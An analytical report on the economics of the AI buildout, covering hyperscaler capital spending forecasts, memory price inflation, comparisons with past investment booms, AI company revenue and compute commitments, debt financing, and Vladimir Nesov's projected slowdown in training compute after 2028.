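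The research firm Gartner forecasts a much larger total for AI spending, $4.05 trillion in 2027, up 47.5 percent from 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). That would be about 3.5 percent of world output. Only $2.4 trillion of it is infrastructure, and most of the rest is software and services. What customers pay for AI software helps pay for servers that Gartner has already counted, so the total is not comparable with a ceiling on investment.

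### Capex in late 2026 and forecasts for 2027

The four largest American spenders increased their capex by 84 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. They had spent over $515 billion since January and told investors in late October to expect $720 to $740 billion for the full year, up from about $640 billion in their January guidance. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion since July because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

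Klein's group adds Oracle and SpaceX, and its six members were investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year by the third quarter. Their quarterly capex had grown sevenfold since the end of 2022, an average factor of about 1.7 a year. Growth was faster after the start of 2025, when capex tripled, roughly doubling each year.

By the end of October, the companies had not given dollar figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Google expected a significant increase. Google also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin, so it had already committed to much of its spending over the next few years. Anthropic, which mostly rents its computing power, said in its IPO filing that it was developing its own data centres and expected its capex to increase significantly.

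Outside forecasters disagree widely about 2027:

- Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend $1 trillion together.
- The research firm TrendForce follows nine companies, adding Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast capex of $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reported.
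- The chief economist of the Swiss bank UBS, Arend Kapteyn, expected hyperscaler capex of $1.75 trillion in November, according to Eastmoney's *AI infrastructure holds up half of global growth* (2026, in Chinese). Kapteyn warned that public opposition to data centres could delay some of this spending and that the stock market could change the forecast a great deal.

TrendForce's total would equal about 1.3 percent of world output and the UBS figure about 1.5 percent. The UBS figure would equal about 5 percent of US GDP, well above the 3 percent that Slok took from analysts' estimates in August.

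Forecasts of this kind have been much too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast just over $520 billion for 2026. The forecast rose to $830 billion by May 2026, in TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), and to $957 billion by October. TrendForce had added ByteDance to the group of companies it counts, but that can explain only a small part of the 84 percent increase. The analysts who expect hyperscaler capex to level off at 3 percent of US GDP may have good reasons, but their forecasts would also flatten after the next year or so if they were simply reluctant to extrapolate. The flattening therefore seems weak evidence that a ceiling is near.

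### How much of the rise is higher prices

A share of GDP measures dollars, and a dollar buys much less memory in 2026 than it did in mid-2025. The price of server DRAM, the working memory of data-centre machines, rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and will rise about another 270 percent during 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). That is a sixfold increase in eighteen months. The price of solid-state storage for businesses rose about 4.5-fold over the same period. Prices for the newest high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the AI chips, hardly changed in 2026, but contract prices for high-bandwidth memory should rise 70 to 140 percent in 2027.

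Microsoft's budget gives a low estimate of how much higher component prices contribute to the growth in spending. In May, TrendForce forecast that the company's capex for the year would rise about 130 percent to $190 billion, and attributed roughly $25 billion of that total to higher prices. That is nearly a quarter of the increase of about $107 billion.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) implies a much higher estimate. It puts memory and flash storage at 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. At the growth rates TrendForce used at the time, the 2026 share would be about $430 billion, and total capex would have risen by about $455 billion in a year. If the average price of all this memory doubled between 2025 and 2026, half of the $430 billion is due to higher prices, which would account for almost half of the rise in capex. If the average price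 tripled, higher prices would account for more than 60 percent of the rise.

These shares may be too high, though. Gartner (2026) expects memory makers to sell $837 billion of memory to all customers in 2026 and just over $1 trillion in 2027. TrendForce's 68 percent would come to about $940 billion in 2027, which would leave very little for phones, laptops, cars and other companies' data centres. Perhaps TrendForce counts what cloud companies pay for memory inside finished servers, including the server makers' mark-up. Dell's results also suggest a smaller effect. Its revenue from AI servers doubled in a year, and EconoTimes reports that this was mainly because Dell sold more of them, and less because prices rose.

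Higher prices therefore probably account for between a quarter and a half of the 2026 increase. TrendForce's nine companies are spending 106 percent more than in 2025, but at 2025 component prices the increase would be between 53 and 79 percent. The boom in physical equipment is still very large, but its growth is closer to the older trend of 70 percent a year than the growth in dollar spending is.

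In the short run, higher memory prices move spending towards the limit faster than computing power grows. Epoch AI's trend for price-performance ends in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices, so price-performance may well have improved less in 2026. The effect need not last, because new factories and manufacturing processes should increase the supply of server memory by 27 percent in 2027, and some long-term contracts signed since the spring of 2026 cap further price rises. If prices fell back, the same share of GDP would buy noticeably more computing.

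### Past booms as ceilings

Earlier investment booms show how much of its output an economy has put into one kind of asset, but their size depends on what is counted. For the technology boom of the late 1990s, Slok puts telecoms investment at 1.2 percent of US GDP at its peak in 2000. Aldasoro and colleagues count all investment in information technology, including software, and get close to 5 percent for the same year. AI spending can look unprecedented or ordinary depending on which figure it is compared with.

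The available figures for railways and electrification are looser. Goldman Sachs says that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies, a group that normally includes both, peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that spending on American AI infrastructure will average 3.63 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, and finds that this would exceed the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms. The two sources' figures are compatible if some earlier boom peaked at 5 percent but averaged less than 3.63 percent.

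American housing investment went higher, peaking at 6.6 percent of GDP in 2005, according to Slok. US defence spending took more than a third of GDP at the height of the Second World War, but most of that money paid for soldiers, weapons and supplies, and the government could ration goods and direct factories, which no technology company can do.

The table uses these peaks as ceilings for US AI investment. It starts from Goldman Sachs's figure of 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026 and assumes that nominal GDP grows 5 percent a year.

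| Past peak (share of US GDP) | Spending grows 50% a year | 70% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, 2000 (1.2%) | already passed | already passed | already passed |
| General-purpose technologies, low end (2%) | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.2 years |
| General-purpose technologies, high end (5%) | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Housing, 2005 (6.6%) | 3.6 years | 2.7 years | 2.0 years |
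| Wartime defence (one third) | 8.2 years | 6.1 years | 4.5 years |

At recent growth rates, AI investment would pass every peacetime boom in the table between 2028 and 2030. In Goldman Sachs's estimates, AI investment is about half as large a share of output worldwide as it is in the United States. At that ratio, it would match the high end of the range for general-purpose technologies at about 2.5 percent of world output, and the housing peak at 3.3 percent. If it reached a ceiling of 5 percent of world output, AI investment in the United States would be about 10 percent of US GDP, unless much more of the building moved abroad.

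One objection to these comparisons is that they measure the level of investment, whereas the economy has to adjust to changes in that level. Some of the housing investment would have happened without a boom, since Americans always build houses. Slok calculates that housing investment rose by 2.2 percentage points of GDP between the mid-1990s and 2005, while hyperscaler capex is set to rise by 2.5 points between 2023 and 2027. Housing investment added 0.5 points a year in its fastest phase, and hyperscaler capex adds about 0.85 in its own.

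The point about change seems right, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the housing spending was all in the US, while the hyperscalers build all over the world. If 58 to 70 percent of their capex is in the US, their US spending would rise by 0.5 to 0.6 points of GDP a year, about the same as the housing boom at its fastest. The total rise would be 1.5 to 1.8 points over four years, compared with a somewhat larger rise over ten years for housing. The larger 2027 forecasts made since August would raise these numbers.

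Other countries have absorbed larger increases in investment than the US AI boom, which had added about 1 percent of GDP by 2025. Aldasoro and colleagues found that commercial property investment in Japan between 1984 and 1991, and mining investment in Australia between 2005 and 2012, each rose by over five times as much relative to GDP, or more than 5 percentage points in seven years. But a single country can draw on equipment and savings from others, so these cases are a doubtful guide to what the whole world could do.

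Investment can also fall sharply after reaching its peak share of GDP. Housing investment fell from 6.2 percent of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0 percent by the end of 2008. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth was, on average, more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after several investment booms than during them. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. If AI spending follows this pattern, it would fall well below its peak share, and growth in computing power would slow by more than a ceiling on spending alone implies.

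### Short-lived chips and long-lived track

Railway track and optical fibre can stay in use for decades, but most AI investment goes into equipment that companies expect to replace within a few years. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35 percent went to data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus.

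Short asset lives could make spending at a given share of GDP harder to sustain. Suppose a country invests 3 percent of GDP in one kind of asset every year, and its GDP grows 5 percent a year. If the asset lasts 40 years, the equipment now wearing out was bought when the economy was a seventh of its present size. Replacing it at its original cost takes about 0.4 percent of GDP, and the rest of the spending adds to the stock. If the asset lasts six years, replacement at original cost takes 2.2 percent of GDP. A railway company can stop building and keep running its trains for decades, but an AI company that stops buying chips will have few working ones left after six or seven years.

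But replacing old chips with new ones that have the same total computing power costs far less than the old ones did. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, a dollar buys 7.5 times as much computing after six years. Matching the computing power of the retired chips would then take about 0.3 percent of GDP, less than the railway's 0.4 percent. Most of the spending that accountants would class as replacement would therefore increase the total amount of computing. So the chips' short lives give little reason to expect computing power to stop growing when spending reaches a ceiling.

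Short asset lives matter more to investors, who have less time to get their money back. To earn a 10 percent return, an asset that lasts 40 years has to bring in about 10 cents a year, after running costs, for every dollar invested, and one that lasts six years has to bring in 23 cents. These figures assume a steady income. If the rent for a given chip falls as fast as chips improve, the six-year asset has to bring in about 42 cents in its first year.

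At current prices, AI data centres seem to meet this threshold easily. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that a fully used data centre with recent Nvidia chips would pay back its cost in about a year at the rental rates of early 2026. That result depends on high rents and full use, and both could fall quickly if supply caught up with demand. The cables in the 1990s fibre networks would still work even if demand came several years later than their builders expected, but servers bought in 2026 will be near the end of their accounting lives by 2032. If demand arrives that late, someone will have to pay for the hardware again.

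## AI company revenue and borrowing as a limit on spending

Most large economies could physically put far more than 1 percent of their output into data centres, but AI companies have to convince investors that revenue from customers will eventually repay the investment.

People and businesses pay AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI for subscriptions and usage. The AI companies rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which pay for chips and buildings with their own cash flow, new debt and new shares. A data centre earns nothing until it opens, so investors must fund it for a year or more before customers start paying.

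### Counting each dollar once

*Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept 42 percent of its revenue after paying for compute in the third quarter of 2026. About 58 cents of every dollar customers spent therefore went to the company's compute suppliers, who use it to recover what they paid for chips. Adding the revenue of Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division and Nvidia would count part of that dollar three times. Commitments also overlap with capex. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Google will use that money to pay for data centres that already count towards its own capex.

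Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, sell compute to Anthropic and own large stakes in it, so part of what they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer AMD agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale in November, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That would pay for about eight months of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate.

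Even sales to outside customers are not fully comparable between companies, because an AI company that sells through a partner can report either the full price the customer paid or only the part it keeps. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report only the part they keep.

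### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its share sale, and added third-quarter results in November. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year.

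Anthropic also publishes a run rate, which estimates yearly revenue from recent sales. It multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. By Ehsan's calculation, the run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October. That is 14 percent in a month, or almost fivefold over a year at the same pace, so growth did not slow further that month. But one busy month can distort this measure, so third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, which gives $68 billion, is a safer figure for comparisons. Anthropic also warned investors that its growth would slow, possibly sharply.

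Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because the accounting value of notes that convert into shares rose.

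OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50 percent in the third quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply that revenue rose by about $3.3 billion while costs rose by about $4.1 billion.

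| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic adjusted operating result | about +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| OpenAI revenue | about $6.7 billion | about $10 billion |
| OpenAI adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |

Anthropic's adjusted results leave out stock-based pay and the donation charges. OpenAI may make different adjustments, but the gap between the two companies' results is too large for this to matter much. Together they lost about $8.4 billion on $27 billion of revenue. OpenAI's forecasts deserve some caution, because in October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

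Anthropic's commitments for future compute are far larger than its revenue. They totaled $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months from October 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

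Some of these contracts may never take effect. When the total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion was in agreements that a party could still end or that depended on conditions, such as suppliers finding the money to build. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70 percent of the value of seven large contracts worth a combined $630 billion was non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

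If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would earn $68 billion in the first year of payments and owe $71 billion for compute alone. To keep compute at 58 percent of revenue, it would have to earn $122 billion, which requires revenue to grow about 25 percent a quarter, roughly half the latest rate. If revenue grew 10 percent a quarter, the payments would take 82 percent of it. These figures slightly overstate the strain if some of the payments buy equipment that Anthropic will use for years.

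A bad year would not bankrupt Anthropic. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these would cover about three years of compute payments at the 2026–2027 level, even with no revenue.

Under the payment schedule, Anthropic's commitments after the first twelve months average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, only 1.7 times as much as in the first year. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so it will soon need many more contracts to continue at that rate. It may well sign them, but its commitments so far are much smaller than the spending that a simple extrapolation would give.

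### Revenue also runs into the size of the economy

Anthropic and OpenAI together earned revenue at a rate of $108 billion a year in the third quarter, or about 0.1 percent of world output. The formula for the time to reach a spending ceiling works equally well for revenue. With world output growing 5 percent a year, it gives these times from the third quarter of 2026:

| Combined revenue as a share of world output | Revenue doubles each year | Revenue triples each year | Revenue grows fivefold each year |
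|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 5% | 6.1 years | 3.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 7.2 years | 4.4 years | 3.0 years |

The growth rate in the right-hand column is close to the two companies' latest quarterly growth. At that rate, customers would spend a twentieth of world output on their products by early 2029. Even if revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level in late 2032. Rapid revenue growth can therefore justify a few more years of rapid spending growth, but both would have to slow at about the same time unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

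### The revenue needed to pay for one year of capex

To earn a return *r*, an asset that costs *K* and lasts *n* years has to bring in this much each year after running costs:

yearly payment = K × r / [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest $1 trillion in AI in 2026. Suppose 65 percent of it goes to servers and networking equipment that last six years, as in Google's latest accounts, and 35 percent to buildings that last 20. For investors to earn a 10 percent annual return, the equipment has to bring in $149 billion a year and the buildings $41 billion, or $190 billion together. If data-centre owners keep 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, they need revenue of about $317 billion a year.

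Goldman Sachs's own estimate of the revenue needed, from September 2026, was about $300 billion a year. A margin of 63 percent instead of 60 would be enough to close the gap. The close match is partly luck, however, because other plausible assumptions move the answer a good deal:

- A margin of 50 percent raises it to about $380 billion.
- A required return of 15 percent also raises it to about $380 billion.
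- Servers that last four years instead of six raise it to about $410 billion.

The gap is much larger if the estimate refers to what final customers pay. The $317 billion is what the owners of data centres have to earn by renting out compute. If AI companies spend 58 percent of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, their customers have to pay about $550 billion to cover that. That is five times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn now. Other companies use most of the world's AI compute, so these two don't have to bring in all of that revenue themselves. Some of the other companies' compute improves search results and advertising, where the extra revenue is hard to see.

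These figures cover equipment bought in a single year, and each further year of capex requires more revenue. If AI investment follows Goldman Sachs's forecast, spending from 2026 to 2028 will total about $4.2 trillion, and by 2029 data-centre owners will need about $1.3 trillion a year in revenue from that spending, or 1 percent of world output.

A ceiling on revenue implies a ceiling on capex. Suppose capex stays at a fixed share of output for a long time while output grows 5 percent a year. Six years' worth of servers and 20 years' worth of buildings will be in use at once, and all of them have to earn their return. Under the same assumptions, yearly revenue from compute has to be about 2.2 times yearly capex.

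Capex of 5 percent of world output would therefore require customers to pay about 11 percent of world output for compute, before AI companies covered any of their other costs. If customers will never pay more than 2 percent of world output for compute, investors can't earn a 10 percent return on capex that stays above 0.9 percent of world output, its current level. Investors who accept a 5 percent return would still need revenue of about 1.75 times capex, so the result doesn't depend much on the return they require. It does depend on the margin, and on companies wanting a return at all. A government, or a company that expects AI to become enormously valuable later, might keep spending without one.

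### Paying with cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from the profits of their other businesses. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that America's largest technology companies first spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's trends put this crossover a year later, probably because of a difference in measurement. Earnings fall when a company writes down the value of old equipment, but operating cash flow does not.

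On those trends, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises by a factor of 1.38 a year. If it reached 100 percent in the third quarter of 2026, it was about 72 percent a year earlier and will be 138 percent a year later. By then the five companies would have to fund more than a quarter of their capex from sources other than operating cash flow, and more if they also paid dividends.

Aldasoro and colleagues expected this in January. They thought debt would have to take over from cash flow, with a rapidly growing part coming from private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. They judged the risks to the wider financial system to be moderate but noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Lenders seem less sure than shareholders that AI companies will meet the high earnings investors expect.

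### Van Nieuwerburgh's $8 trillion to $10 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh's paper examines how much money outside investors may have to supply. The March 2026 draft starts with a 200-megawatt campus for training AI, which costs $8.2 billion, made up of $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power connection and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment. That is $41 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's $38 billion. Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, a thousand times the campus's capacity. At the same cost per gigawatt, that comes to $8.2 trillion, or an average of 2.8 percent of US GDP over the eight years from 2025 to 2032. The later version, published by the Brookings Institution, raises the central case to $10.3 trillion and the average to 3.63 percent.

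These totals describe what developers hope to build. The United States had about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote the draft, and another 36 under construction. The rest of the 200 gigawatts existed only as plans, some of which will surely fail. On the other hand, the March calculation includes the purchase of each server only once, although a server installed in 2025 will need replacing by about 2031. The average of $1.0 to $1.3 trillion a year is around twice what Goldman Sachs expects the US to invest in 2026, so the projection is ambitious, but it is well below what recent growth rates would give.

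Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the hyperscalers' extra compute will take $2.9 trillion of investment worldwide from 2025 to 2028, more than half of it from outside the companies. About 60 percent of the total would be equity. The rest would be debt: roughly $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, in which a lender bundles claims on future rents and sells them to investors.

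Parts of the AI boom depend more on debt than the boom as a whole appears to. Hyperscalers spend much of their own money on chips, while outside lenders finance buildings and power supply, where debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost.

Meta's 2-gigawatt Hyperion data centre cost about $30 billion, and Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, or 90 percent of the cost. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under a series of four-year leases, and can leave at each renewal. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to make up the difference. This guarantee helps explain why the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the debt an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

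The joint venture pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly, which adds over $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet, although it is certain to pay one or the other. Meta's willingness to pay so much for this suggests that hyperscalers already worry about how much debt they show to shareholders. The money also seems to cover only the buildings and power supply, not the chips, since Hyperion cost $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the $13 billion that the March draft allows for those two items.

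Arrangements like this are now common enough to distort comparisons of capex with cash flow. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. A company that leases a data centre commits to paying for it without reporting the capex, so the hyperscalers may already rely on outside money more than their accounts show.

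Van Nieuwerburgh thinks that trouble in one part of this system could easily spread. Many data centres have a single tenant, usually a hyperscaler, and the hyperscalers depend on a few AI developers. If demand fell, a hyperscaler could move its work into the data centres it owns and give up the ones it rents, so outside lenders might lose money first. Late deliveries of chips or grid connections would also hurt lenders who expected rent from a working site. Lenders who plan to sell a loan have less reason to check it carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh does not think these risks make a crisis imminent, but told Columbia Business School that builders in past infrastructure booms often took on too much debt because they misjudged the timing, and that many went bust even when what they built was useful.

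### Whether revenue catches up before credit tightens

The best evidence that revenue is catching up comes from Anthropic, which earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it still earned about $1.72, despite the expensive short-term rentals. The number of its customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, which makes Anthropic's revenue less dependent on a few buyers.

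Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing to AI companies, gives a rougher check. Ehsan reports that its quarterly revenue grew 39 percent in the year to the third quarter, to $46 billion. The increase is about $52 billion when annualized. If the division accounts for 65 percent of Amazon's planned capex in 2026, as it did in the third quarter, it will spend about $143 billion and need about $45 billion of new yearly revenue under the break-even calculation. Cloud revenue is therefore growing at least as fast as the calculation requires, although Amazon doesn't disclose how much of the increase comes from Anthropic, which Amazon helps to finance.

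The case that credit will tighten first rests on lenders and shareholders having different interests. A shareholder in a successful AI company may make many times their investment, but Hyperion's lenders earn 6.58 percent however well AI does. They therefore have good reason to stop lending once failure looks somewhat more likely, even if revenue is still growing fast. Bazilian (2026) argued in July, in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, that it was still unclear whether the new data centres would generate enough cash and whether markets could absorb the debt.

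By November, investors also worried that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several data-centre developers and smaller cloud companies. Higher rates hurt developers more than chip buyers because buildings take longer to pay off. Raising the required return from 10 to 15 percent adds 36 percent to the yearly payment on a building that lasts 20 years, but only 15 percent to the payment on a server that lasts six. Developers' financing problems would still affect AI companies, since some of Anthropic's future compute depends on its suppliers finding finance.

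Falling prices could hurt both AI companies and their lenders. According to Nolan, new model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This reduction was small compared with growth of $5.4 billion, but competition could cause larger ones while payments for compute stay fixed.

Credit seems likely to tighten before revenue stops growing, and it will probably tighten for indebted developers and OpenAI before it does for the hyperscalers. OpenAI is losing money at a rate of about $44 billion a year and cannot continue without new investors. The hyperscalers could keep building from their own cash flow, but if they had to rely on that alone, their capex would grow about 23 percent a year instead of 70. With chips improving at their recent rate, the compute they buy would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year instead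 of 2.5. Both would still grow much faster than the economy. If AI revenue also fell short of expectations, the hyperscalers' cash flow would grow more slowly, because a rising share of it comes from renting compute to AI companies.

Some forecasts for 2027 imply a great deal of borrowing. If the hyperscalers' capex roughly equals their cash flow in 2026, at $794 billion, cash flow alone could pay for about $980 billion in 2027. Reaching the $1.75 trillion that UBS forecasts would take about $770 billion more from lenders and shareholders, around half of what Morgan Stanley expected outside investors to supply from 2025 through 2028.

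## Vladimir Nesov's estimate of the slowdown in training compute after 2028

If annual funding from lenders and shareholders stopped growing, the largest training systems could grow only as fast as chips became cheaper. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the computing power of these systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase at the slower pace would take until about 2050.

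The estimate applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029 and no new method brings a sudden jump in capability. Nesov did not particularly expect both conditions to hold but could not confidently rule it out.

### From three training systems to 2050

Nesov started with three systems, two years apart:

| Year | System | Chips | Computing power (FLOP per second) | Cost |
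|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The one that trained GPT-4 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | Typical for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 | 100,000 Nvidia H100s | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwells | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |

Nesov put the growth over these four years at about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. The rounded figures in the table give 153-fold, or 3.5 times a year.

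In 2024, 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, cost about $45,000, including servers and networking. Two years later, a Blackwell chip cost about $55,000 on the same basis and was 2.5 times as fast, so the same computing power cost $22,000. Performance per dollar therefore doubled, improving 1.42 times a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.39. Over the same two years, the cost of a whole system rose from about $4.5 billion to $25 billion, or 2.35 times a year.

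At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 system borderline plausible and thought the 2030 system probably couldn't be built unless AI became much more capable beforehand. The 2028 system could train a model with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in three and a half months if it ran at 40 percent of its top speed. If funding then stopped growing, computing power would grow only 1.4 times a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take ln(2,000)/ln(1.4), or 22.6 years.

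The growth rates in the estimate are slightly inconsistent. If costs grow 2.35-fold a year and price-performance improves 1.42-fold a year, computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, not 3.55-fold. The cost figure covers only the last two years, when growth was a little slower. If growth stayed at 3.3-fold a year until 2028, the total increase in computing power since 2022 would be 1,700-fold, and repeating that increase would still take 22 years.

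Nesov's growth rate also agrees with Epoch AI's trend for training compute. Nesov's figure of 3.55 times a year counts only the speed of the system, and it rises to 5.0 once we include the 1.4-fold yearly increase in the length of training runs. If hardware costs grew at the slower rate that Pilz and colleagues found, they would rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $90 billion in 2028 and would not reach $770 billion until 2031.

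This estimate of the Abilene site's cost is too low, however. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Nesov estimated that buildings, power and cooling add $15 billion, for a total of $40 to $45 billion. At the same growth rate, a complete site would cost about $235 billion in 2028 and $1.3 trillion in 2030. Spending would therefore reach any given limit only about seven months earlier.

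Nesov bases his limit on what he judges one company could finance, not on a share of GDP. A $770 billion system would equal about 0.6 percent of world output in 2030, which is below most of the ceilings people have proposed for the whole industry. The $140 billion system also looks more affordable now than it did in 2025. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, though only part of that could go into one training system.

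The assumption about commercial success looks weaker too. Nesov estimated from today's technology giants that a company selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world could earn around $100 billion a year. Revenue might stay near that level for a while unless AI got much better, in which case companies could compete for part of the tens of trillions of dollars that the world pays its workers. Anthropic's run rate had already reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026.

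### Why the slowdown is a ratio of logarithms

Nesov describes growth of 1.4 times a year as about 3.7 times slower than growth of 3.55 times a year. The number compares how long the same increase takes at each rate. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it needs to grow *N*-fold is

T = ln(N) / ln(g)

Dividing the time at the slower rate by the time at the faster one removes *N*:

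slowdown = ln(3.55) / ln(1.4) = 1.267 / 0.336 ≈ 3.8

Nesov's figure of 3.7 differs only because of rounding. The doubling time of compute rises from 6.6 months to 25 months, and an increase that took six years takes about 22.6. Dividing the annual growth factors, 3.55 by 1.4, gives 2.5, and dividing the growth rates, 255 percent by 40 percent, gives 6.4, but neither ratio measures how much longer the same increase takes.

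The waiting time matters because AI seems to improve by a roughly similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Nesov concludes that exponential growth in compute has produced steady rather than accelerating progress, and that slower exponential growth would slow progress without stopping it.

Even so, another 2,000-fold increase might achieve less than the first, because developers would have run out of new text. Nesov estimated that a model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Developers might have only 100 trillion usable tokens, which they would have to repeat 14 times. Experiments on much smaller datasets suggest that repeating text up to five times works almost as well as adding new text, but that the benefit is much weaker by the fifteenth repetition.

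Flat funding is also a stricter assumption than convergence. Under convergence, compute for the largest runs would still grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so the slowdown would be 3.1-fold and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years instead of 22.6.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

One reader of the post tried to check the result from the supply side. The reader treated training compute as the product of four things: the performance of each square millimetre of chip, the area of chips the world makes, the share of those chips used in one run, and the length of the run. The reader expected the first three to grow by factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year for the next few years, a combined factor of 3.3, which is close to Nesov's 3.55.

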